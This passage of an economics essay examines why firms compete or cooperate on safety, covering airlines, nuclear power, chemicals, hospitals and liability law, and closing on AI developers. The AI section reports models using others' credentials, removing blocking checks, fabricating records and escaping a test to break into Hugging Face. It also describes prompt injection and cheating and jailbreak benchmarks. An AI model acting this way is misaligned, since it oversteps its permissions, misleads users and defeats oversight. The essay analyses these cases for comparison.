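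### What crashes cost the other airlines

Even the airline that crashes seems to lose little. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared airlines' traffic after accidents with the traffic otherwise expected. They found little or no effect before the US deregulated fares in 1978, and weak evidence of one afterwards. Savage puts their estimate of the loss at 10–15% of one month's demand. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, calculate that 15% is about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline, while the fall in stock-market value after an accident averaged only $4.5 million.

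Savage also cites Wong and Yeh's 2003 study of Taiwan, which found that after a crash an airline lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average. That adds up to about 55% of a month's demand, roughly four times the American loss, although Savage calls the two results similar. The study also found that demand for the other airlines fell by about 5%. If that drop lasted as long, a Taiwanese airline lost about as much from a competitor's crash as an American airline lost from its own.

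The 5% loss is also a net figure. If a quarter of the customers who left the crashed airline had moved to a rival of the same size, the rival would have gained 5.5%. More than 10% of its own customers would then have had to stay away for it to end up 5% down.

All these estimates may be too low because, as Savage points out, an airline that has crashed often cuts its fares to win passengers back. Malaysia Airlines did this in 2014, after one plane disappeared in March and another was lost over Ukraine in July. Corbet (2020) found that it cut fares further after each disaster and that its traffic still fell rapidly, especially in Asia. But two disasters in five months is an extreme case, so we can learn little from it about the usual cost of one.

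Share prices make it possible to separate switching from fear. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) looked at the airlines that had not crashed and measured how much each one's routes overlapped with those of the airline that had. In simplified form, they estimated

r = a + b × overlap

where r is the unusual movement in the rival's share price. An airline with no shared routes has nobody to pick up from the one that crashed, so a measures the effect on the whole industry, and b measures what a direct competitor gains from switching. They found evidence of both effects. With invented values of −1% for a and +4% for b, a rival would gain from the crash only if its overlap was above a quarter.

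Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes* that rivals' share prices fell after crashes that killed many people but rose after crashes with few deaths. An airline therefore can't know in advance whether it would profit from a competitor's accident, and the accidents that get the most publicity are the most likely to hurt it.

Delta had no part in the collision near Washington in January 2025, but its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that growth in corporate travel and bookings "stalled considerably" afterwards, Business Travel News reported. Corporate revenue had been growing by 10% a year until then. Delta soon cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by $500 million, and Bastian attributed about half of the cut to snowstorms, the Los Angeles wildfires and changes in bookings after the collision, according to Travel Weekly's *With demand decreasing, U.S. airlines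 revise forecasts*. American, whose regional jet was in the collision, had hoped for revenue growth of up to 5% and now expected none. In its filing, it blamed both the crash and weak domestic leisure travel, NBC Connecticut reported.

These statements don't show how much the collision cost Delta, because consumers were also losing confidence in the economy, one of Delta's own planes flipped over while landing in Toronto in February, and executives tend to blame bad quarters on events outside their control. But Bastian described a loss from a competitor's accident, and no gain.

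### Drugs and the same mechanism

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that companies that recalled drugs or cars lost far more stock market value than the recall itself cost, and that their competitors lost value too. One would expect competitors to gain when a drug is withdrawn, because patients still need treatment. Three years later Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little of the effect left, so the drug result deserves more weight.

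The withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx suggests why one firm's accident might hurt a competitor. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Pfizer sold Celebrex, which works in the same way, and could have hoped to pick up many of Merck's patients. But in December a trial linked high doses of Celebrex to heart problems too. Celebrex sales fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to about $1.7 billion in 2005. Older painkillers that worked differently were in a better position to benefit.

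After an accident, a company's competitors seem to gain if customers think the cause was specific to that company, and to lose if they think it was something the competitors also use.

### Shared suppliers and infrastructure

Sometimes competitors use the same equipment. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, crashed into the sea, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. A flight-control system that relied on a single sensor had pushed both planes' noses down. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, so airlines that had never had an accident with it also lost the use of their 737 MAX planes.

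Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, studied how the MAX grounding affected US airlines. Only Southwest, American and United had been flying the MAX in the United States, and Southwest operated two-thirds of those flights. American and United had idle planes of other types to replace it, and their fares rose about as much as their operating costs. Southwest flew only 737s and had little spare capacity, so its fares rose five times as much as its costs. (The paper's dollar figures for those costs don't agree with each other, so the ratio is safer to quote.) The study treats the grounding as a loss of planes and assumes that it didn't put passengers off flying, so it can't show whether fear played any part.

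Passengers who fear a type of aircraft can avoid it, but they don't seem to do so for long. In the two weeks after a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, ticket sales for flights on DC-10s fell by 36%. *After the Crash*, a study of the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago, used market shares to check whether passengers had switched to other aircraft, and found no detectable resistance to the DC-10 less than a year later.

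Airlines also share airports and air traffic control, and they can't switch to a competitor of either. On 13 November 2026 the US air traffic control network began to give controllers inconsistent data, and the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Officials said that newly added technology had overloaded older routers and switches. By 11.30 that night airlines had cancelled nearly 10,000 flights, including more than 2,200 each at Delta and American and 1,800 at United, according to Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) describes a similar stop in 2023, which the FAA traced to contract workers who had deleted files by mistake. Nobody was hurt on either occasion, but airlines with excellent pilots and mechanics were as exposed to these failures as airlines with poor ones,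 and they have as much reason to press for a better system.

Carmakers share suppliers too. The Japanese company Takata made airbags for 19 carmakers. The chemical that inflated them, ammonium nitrate, could break down after years in heat and humidity, which could make the metal canister burst and throw fragments at the driver. The fault killed more than 25 people in the United States alone and led to the largest recall in the country's history, covering about 67 million airbags. In 2017, Takata admitted that it had given carmakers false test data, and it went bankrupt.

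A car buyer frightened by the recall couldn't easily avoid the problem by changing brands. Crash tests, which carmakers often advertise, didn't help either, because testers crash new cars and the airbags took years to become dangerous. No carmaker had anything to gain by finding the cause alone, so ten competitors, including Toyota, Honda, Ford and GM, set up a joint testing group and hired a rocket-engine company to find it.

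### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation got out.

Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too, a valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that it could happen again, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

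American utilities had little reason at the time to study each other's mistakes. Each usually had a monopoly in its own area, so a household frightened by one utility's reactor couldn't buy its electricity from another, and s in the formula above was zero. Utilities with nuclear plants could only lose from an accident at another utility's plant, because it affected them through regulators, investors and public opinion. After this accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing new operating licences for a time and ordered changes at plants across the country.

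A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The standard account is the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title is a phrase people in the industry used to describe their position.

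INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities and spends about two weeks watching people work. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, so no utility can advertise a good one, but when the chief executives meet, it tells them how their plants compare. Rees describes how uncomfortable this is for the executives whose plants rank lowest.

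Besides embarrassment, a utility with poor grades may face higher premiums from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company through which the utilities insure their plants against damage. The company also requires INPO membership. INPO can also take its criticism directly to a utility's directors. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In early 1988 it sent the utility's directors a harsh letter, and the two top executives soon left.

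The Price-Anderson Act gives the utilities another reason to watch one another. Congress passed it in 1957 to limit what nuclear companies would owe the public after an accident, and in 1975 it added a form of pooled liability. Each site has to carry about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs the public more than that, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to

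95 × $166 million ≈ $15.8 billion

An operator with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.3 billion for somebody else's accident.

The pool also gives a utility less reason than it should have to be careful on its own. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. After the first $500 million, the utilities split the remaining $9.5 billion equally among their reactors, at $100 million each. A utility with a single reactor would pay only about 1% of the damage it had caused, though it would also lose its plant and probably its managers. The other utilities would pay nearly all the rest, so they have good reason to want inspectors in its control room.

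The industry's record improved a great deal after 1979. A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and about once in 1990. We can't tell how much of this INPO achieved, because every operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and a reactor that keeps shutting down loses its owner money. INPO's visits missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, the same plant as in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor, leaving a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

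An arrangement like this can work among companies that compete. From the late 1990s, many reactors passed to companies that sell electricity in competitive wholesale markets, and INPO carried on as before. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared plants before and after the change and found no sign that safety had got worse and some sign that it had improved. But the companies had started cooperating when they had nothing to lose by it, and electricity buyers still don't choose a supplier for the safety of its reactors.

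Oil companies are a harder case. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the presidential commission that investigated it recommended an industry body similar to INPO. It also warned that oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard their technology, problems that nuclear utilities had not faced. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its trade association, although the commission had argued that the body should be independent of it.

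### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people in the surrounding neighbourhoods. The public blamed chemical companies in general, much as it had turned against the whole nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. Congress soon required American plants to report the toxic chemicals they released.

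Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Every member had to sign up to principles and codes of practice on matters such as process safety, pollution and transport. Members assessed their own progress. In the early years the association sent no independent inspectors and expelled no members for falling short.

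A shared reputation gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it also gives each of them a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and a $1 million safety improvement at one of them would save the industry $5 million in lost trust. If the benefit is spread evenly, the company that pays for the improvement gets back only $50,000. It would rather sign the industry's safety principles, use the industry's logo and let the other 99 spend the money. If every company does this, none of them improves and the logo becomes worthless.

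King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this had happened. They followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release reports that Congress had required after Bhopal. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of penalties, which let a company with a bad record join for the good name and then do little.

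Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't isolate the programme's effect. Members may have been companies that would have improved slowly anyway. But that explanation does little to defend the programme, since its purpose was to make such companies do better.

Responsible Care may still have benefited its members. Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices less once Responsible Care existed. If so, the programme reduced the harm from other companies' accidents without making members' own plants cleaner, which would have eased some of the pressure to clean them up.

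The strongest evidence in favour of Responsible Care comes from accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participating plants had considerably fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme. This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerned routine pollution rather than explosions and leaks. The results may differ because a company that has an accident loses workers, equipment and production, so it gets much more than a hundredth of the benefit of preventing one, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. The trade association later required independent certification, which suggests that it too no longer thought self-assessment was enough.

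INPO could punish companies, unlike the early Responsible Care programme. The nuclear industry also had about 50 companies, each with a licence that the NRC could withdraw. There were thousands of chemical companies, and they could stay outside Responsible Care and still share its benefits.

### Children's hospitals

American children's hospitals have the most explicit rule against competing on safety. One guiding principle of their network, Solutions for Patient Safety, is that member hospitals "will NOT compete on safety", according to *Hospital Improvement and Innovation Network*, a page from Children's Mercy, a member hospital in Kansas City. *Impact of a Pressure Injury Prevention Bundle*, a study of bedsores in the network, describes this as a commitment that senior hospital leaders must make.

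The network's clinical head, Anne Lyren, described its origins in a talk published as Barnes-Jewish Hospital's *Act Like a Child Learning from Pediatric Patient Safety*. In 2009 the state of Ohio was about to make hospitals publish safety figures that had little to do with children. The chief executives of Ohio's eight children's hospitals offered to report figures that suited children and, in return, to work together to eliminate serious harm.

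Two of the eight hospitals are in Cleveland, 400 yards apart, and Lyren says they "compete voraciously" for patients and staff. The executives and their lawyers were nervous about cooperating, but she says the people who looked after patients were not. By 2026 the network had 153 hospitals in the United States and Canada.

The network's members share their results more openly than airlines or nuclear plants do. Each year the network sends them a report that names the hospitals with the lowest rates of each kind of harm, gives those rates, and lists a contact for advice. Dozens of hospitals also post their own results on public websites. The rule lets a hospital show the public how safe it is, but forbids it to use that against another hospital.

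Fear of spillover can't be the main reason for the rule, because an infection at one children's hospital doesn't make parents suspicious of all the others, and the hospitals have no mutual insurer. The threat of badly designed regulation started the network, as the fear of harsher regulation helped to start INPO. Professional ethics probably keeps it going, because a nurse who knows how to prevent an infection wouldn't want to keep that knowledge from another hospital.

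Its results look impressive. Lyren reports that the Ohio hospitals cut both surgical infections and harmful drug reactions by more than half within two years. Across the wider network, serious falls are down by 82%. Breathing tubes now come out by accident about 0.4 times per 100 days on a ventilator, down from 1.1 in 2016, when the hospitals began working on the problem. Many doctors had told Lyren that this kind of harm was unpreventable. The network estimates that it has spared more than 33,000 children from harm and saved $776 million.

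Those totals rest on the assumption that the network caused the improvement. AHRQ PSNet's *Children's Hospitals' Solutions for Patient Safety Collaborative Impact on Hospital-Acquired Harm*, a US government agency's summary of a 2017 study, notes that the study had no comparison hospitals outside the network. A later analysis of 99 member hospitals accounted for trends that began before each one joined. It found improvement in three of eight kinds of harm: bloodstream infections from central lines, serious falls, and harmful drug reactions. So the network probably helped, but by less than its own figures suggest. Neither study can show whether the rule against competing made a difference, because the hospitals adopted it together with shared training, standard procedures and monthly reporting.

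The hospitals may also have given up less than it seems. *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals* notes that there is no agreed measure of a hospital's overall safety, and that public safety figures have been of limited use to people choosing a hospital. A hospital could have cited its rate of falls or infections to claim it was safer than the one 400 yards away, but parents would have had no reliable way to compare the two hospitals' overall safety.

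## How does liability affect whether firms compete or cooperate on safety?

A firm can lose customers because of a rival's accident, but its own accidents can also get it sued. If it expects to pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent accidents that its customers would never hear about or would not blame on it.

### Paying for harm that buyers can't see

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw maker that can add a $25 guard, which saves the average buyer $100 in accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more, so the maker adds the guard. Buyers who don't will choose a cheaper saw without one. But if the maker has to compensate people who get hurt, leaving out the guard saves it $25 and costs it an average of $100 in compensation, so it adds the guard whatever its customers know.

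In general, a firm that pays for all the harm it causes does best by choosing the amount of spending on care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm an accident does. Nothing in the formula depends on what buyers can see, which is why liability can do some of the work of competition.

Liability also changes prices. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, so a maker that has to pay for the harm charges $11. A competitor whose widget also costs $10 to make but does only 50 cents of harm can charge $10.50. The safer company can then win customers on price, even if neither company mentions safety.

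### When the firm doesn't pay

The incentive weakens if the firm doesn't expect to pay in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied firms that could do more harm than they have money to pay for. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster, and could remove the risk for $5 million a year. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so removing the risk is worth the money. But the company can't lose more than its $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend the $5 million. Shavell (2005) points out that such companies also take part in dangerous activities too often, because other people bear much of the harm.

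A firm may also escape liability because nobody takes it to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the disappearing defendant problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, a patient can't easily show that the drug caused their heart attack. If only one victim in five can prove the cause, the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm.

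Harm that appears late has a similar effect. At 5% interest, a $1 million claim that arrives in 30 years costs a company about $230,000 today, and the managers who made the safety decision will probably have retired by then. Takata's case combined two of these problems, because its airbags took years to become dangerous and the company then went bankrupt.

### Cars

Polinsky and Shavell write that an injured American can sue a manufacturer on three grounds: a defective design, a mistake in making that particular unit, or the lack of a reasonable warning. To win on design, the victim essentially has to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. This is easier to show when a competitor already sells the safer design, so one carmaker's improvement can increase the legal risk for those that don't copy it.

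A safety claim can create legal risk. In 1932 the supreme court of Washington state ruled that a driver who had lost an eye when a pebble broke his windscreen could use Ford's catalogues as evidence against the company, because they described the glass as shatter-proof. But a carmaker that quotes a crash-test grade claims only that the model did well on a particular test, and someone hurt in a different kind of crash couldn't easily show that this was false. Published tests therefore probably make safety claims legally safer as well as more believable.

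It is hard to find evidence that lawsuits have made cars safer. Polinsky and Shavell summarise work by John Graham, who looked for an effect of product liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found essentially none. Graham also studied five specific safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode. He concluded that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Ford modified older Pintos that a new federal standard didn't cover, although a jury might have taken this as an admission of guilt. But Graham thought lawsuits had sped up some improvements, partly because they brought bad publicity.

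### Airlines

The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, sets the liability rules for most international flights. An airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a limit, which rose in December 2024 to 151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies. That is about $202,500, according to *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. There is no overall cap, but the airline can avoid paying the rest of a claim by showing that it wasn't negligent, according to the South African law firm Deneys.

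For a crash that kills 150 people, strict liability comes to about $30 million, or 2% of the harm if a life is valued at $10 million. Liability for the other 98% depends on negligence, which the airline must disprove. This will often be difficult because most accidents come from a chain of failures. The treaty also requires governments to make their airlines carry adequate insurance, so an airline with enough cover pays for a crash mostly through higher premiums.

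Under these rules, an airline owes the same compensation whether or not it has claimed to be safer than its rivals. So the cost of compensation does little to explain why airlines don't make such claims, though it helps to explain why they haven't competed by cutting safety.

### Drugs and vaccines

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein. Some of the drug reached an artery, and doctors had to amputate her forearm. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, arguing that the label should have told clinicians to use a drip, which almost eliminates this risk. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic.

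In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug maker Wyeth argued that it couldn't be liable because the FDA had approved its drug's label. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. FDA rules allow a company to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and the company is responsible for its label at all times. The result might have been different if Wyeth could have shown that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

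Makers of generic drugs don't face the same threat. In the US Supreme Court's *Pliva v. Mensing* (2011), two patients had developed a movement disorder after taking generic versions of the stomach drug metoclopramide. The manufacturers argued that they couldn't have added a warning because federal rules required them to use the brand-name drug's label, and they won by five votes to four. Two years later the court also blocked lawsuits over a generic drug's design if they depend on its warnings, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules generic drug design defect claims preempted by federal law* (2013). A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic. Patients can't sue a generic manufacturer over an inadequate label, and the manufacturer can't improve the label to win customers.

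FDA rules already encourage brand-name drug companies to warn about their own drugs' dangers and to be careful about comparing them with other drugs. The threat of lawsuits gives them more reason to do both, since leaving out a warning or making an unproven claim of superiority may cost millions.

Congress went further with childhood vaccines. Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87, although the vaccine hadn't changed, according to research by Richard Manning that Polinsky and Shavell cite. A 1986 law set up a federal fund from which people who believe a vaccine injured them can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine protects against. The law also protects manufacturers from lawsuits over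 unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that the law rules out design-defect lawsuits too, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011).

A company that developed a safer vaccine would pay the same tax as its competitors, so the scheme gives it no financial reward for safety. Any such reward has to come from licensing decisions and the trust of doctors and parents. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines were in a similar position in 2020, because a separate emergency law protected them from almost all lawsuits. Fear of paying damages therefore can't explain much of their joint pledge not to rush.

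### Do lawsuits keep firms quiet?

If a company records a fault or tells its competitors about one, a lawyer may later use this against it in court. In Levine's case, the trial judge noted that the record contained at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s. It is harder to prove that a company ignored reports it never collected, so heavy liability may discourage firms from collecting them.

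But records can also protect a company. The same judge looked for evidence that Wyeth had "earnestly attempted" to strengthen the relevant warning and found none. Letters showing that Wyeth had asked for a clear warning and the FDA had refused would have been its best defence.

The law also limits what plaintiffs can use as evidence. Congress has barred people who sue for damages after an air crash from using the federal investigators' report. Since 1997, federal courts have generally stopped plaintiffs from citing a later improvement as proof that the original product was defective, so a company that copied Ford's Pinto repairs today would face less legal risk. The carmakers' data pool reduces the risk in another way, because its combined results would be of little use to someone suing a single company. American carmakers share crash data even though they can be sued over almost any serious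 defect. It is hard to tell how much more they would share without the threat of lawsuits, since companies rarely announce that they are withholding information.

### Insurers as judges of safety

A firm that can prove it is safe may gain from liability, because its insurer can charge it less. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a firm's risk, unlike a magazine that ranks products. A company with a 2% chance each year of a $50 million claim costs its insurer $1 million a year on average. If the company halves that risk and the insurer can tell, its premium should fall by about $500,000 a year.

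Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that requiring firms to buy liability insurance tends to make them more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take. If insurers can't, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careless firm pays the same premium as a careful one.

Insurers usually learn about risk from past claims. One traditional actuarial rule treats a firm's own record as fully reliable once it contains about 1,082 claims, which is the number needed for a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true average. With a smaller number of claims, n, the insurer gives the firm's record a weight of

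Z = √(n / 1,082)

and gives the rest of the weight to the industry average. Suppose the average premium is $10 million and a firm's own record would justify $5 million. If the record contains 270 claims, Z is about a half and the firm pays about $7.5 million. If it contains one crash, Z is about 3% and the firm pays $9.85 million.

If an airline's premium depended mostly on the whole industry's crash record, the airline would save almost nothing by being twice as safe, and a competitor's crash would raise its premium nearly as much as its own. Ordinary insurance against rare disasters therefore starts to resemble pooled liability. Insurers can get better information by inspecting firms, and the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly for this reason. Car insurers already have plenty of claims data. They pay for crashes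 in every make of car, so they gain when drivers choose safer ones, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to publish safety ratings. An airline's premium is normally private, so passengers can't use it to compare airlines.

### How much does liability explain?

Carmakers, airlines and drugmakers all face lawsuits over serious harm, but they treat safety claims very differently, so liability can't be the main reason for the difference. Makers of small aircraft face product liability and strict FAA rules, yet Cirrus Design became the leading seller of four-seat, single-engine planes partly by fitting a parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground, according to Polinsky and Shavell. Its customers are choosing a plane they will fly themselves and can see the parachute, while airline passengers have no comparable feature to look at.

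Small aircraft also show that heavier liability doesn't always make a product safer. Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Nelson and Drews's *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008) found that the increase cut sales of new planes by 90%, which left pilots flying older ones and raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small planes once they were 18 years old. According to a study co-author's account in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the chance of an accident then fell by about 13.6%, apparently because owners who could no longer sue changed how much they flew and how they flew.

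Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability adds little to the safety of widely sold products, because customers and regulators already press for it. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in the late 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study blamed the drivers. Few court judgments would cost a carmaker that much. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) published a response to the article. Polinsky and Shavell's evidence covers only a few industries, and they accept that buyers and regulators may be unusually attentive in those. Even so, buyers' knowledge explains much better than liability does why carmakers advertise their safety and airlines don't. Liability probably matters more for airline safety spending that passengers can't see, and for how readily drugmakers warn about their own products.

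Liability matters most when the victims aren't customers. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in that quarter to $23.6 billion in the next. The spill ruined fishermen's livelihoods, but it didn't affect the petrol Exxon's customers were buying. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for making firms pay is stronger when they harm people who aren't their customers.

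## Can anyone tell which AI developer is safer?

Anyone who uses an AI system every day learns something about its safety. Users notice when it gets a fact wrong in a field they know well, when it gives a harmful reply, or when clever wording gets it to break its rules. They can also ask a competitor's system the same question within a minute, while airline passengers have no similarly quick way to compare airlines.

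Other faults stay hidden even from the user. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several that the company found by using AI agents to search its models for misbehaviour. Some models used other people's credentials to finish a task. Others removed checks that blocked their progress, or made up replacement records without telling the user. A customer has no reason to doubt records that look complete, so in this respect AI is a credence good.

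Customers know even less about what happens inside the company, such as how well it guards its models against theft or what it lets unreleased models do. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during its own tests because of a set-up mistake. Using ChatGPT or Claude would not have revealed either danger.

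### Who gets hurt

A test at another company harmed Hugging Face, and choosing AI products carefully would not have protected it. But some AI risks do fall on the customer. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads for its user. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email could lose data this way, so it has good reason to pay for a model that resists such attacks. Developers could compete on this resistance much as carmakers compete on crash protection.

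Large disasters are different because customers have little financial reason to choose a developer that guards against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, or $100 million if a life is valued at $10 million. Spread over 8 billion people, that is about one cent per person a year. A customer who switched to a more careful developer wouldn't save even that cent, because the careless one would keep selling its model to everyone else.

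Some buyers would pay more to avoid contributing to harm to strangers. But they would need to know which developer deserved the money.

### What developers publish about themselves

A system card is the first place to look, and it can be very detailed. But each developer chooses its own tests and mostly compares a new model with its own older ones. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists prompt injections much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A business choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic can't tell from this which company's models resist them better.

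Drug labels are hard to compare too, but the FDA decides what goes on them. An AI developer has more freedom over what to emphasise. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out unfavourable findings from outside testers that are in its system card. Socket sells security software, so it has an interest in such stories, but anyone can check this claim against the two documents.

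### Grading the companies

The best-known outside rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven academics and campaigners graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. No company got above a C- in the area that covers catastrophic loss of control.

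The index is the only rating with recent scores that looks closely at what customers can't see. Its reviewers considered whether a company protects whistleblowers and who can stop a release, which no one could learn by testing the finished product. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group.

The same judges grade all nine companies, but they don't use a standard test, and they choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is bigger than the disagreement among the judges. Much of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish or to answer in a survey. Only five of the eight companies in the previous edition returned the survey, according to Fortune (2025).

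A company can therefore raise its grade by documenting what it already does. The institute advises several companies to publish a full safety framework, which would help outsiders but wouldn't by itself make a model behave better. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies may have changed a great deal in seven months, but a few documents may also be enough to move a company in the middle of the table.

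SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its highest score in July 2025 was 35%, for Anthropic. The ratings are based mostly on documents and procedures. Researchers have compared IIHS crash-test grades for cars with the deaths that followed, but nobody has shown that AI companies with higher grades go on to cause less harm. For catastrophes, there is nothing yet to compare the grades with.

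### Giving every model the same test

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a crash test. It gives each chatbot the same dangerous requests and grades the replies from Poor to Excellent. In the first results, in December 2024, most of the well-known models got Good or Very Good, so the grades were little help in choosing between them. That version also tested only what a chatbot wrote, so it couldn't detect an agent that deletes files it shouldn't touch.

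The newest attempt is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself, runs new models on them and publishes every result. It keeps the questions private so that they stay out of developers' training data. Coverage is still uneven, with 54 models compared on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse but only 20 on how often agents cheat.

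The ranking depends on the test. Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's index. But according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's two best models and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best. Attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

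Two models from the same developer can differ more than models from rival developers. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Nissan similarly sells both the Sentra and the more dangerous Versa. The tracker can help a buyer choose a model for a particular job, but the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

The gaps also depend on who is attacking. Gray Swan puts the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, somebody who made 50 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

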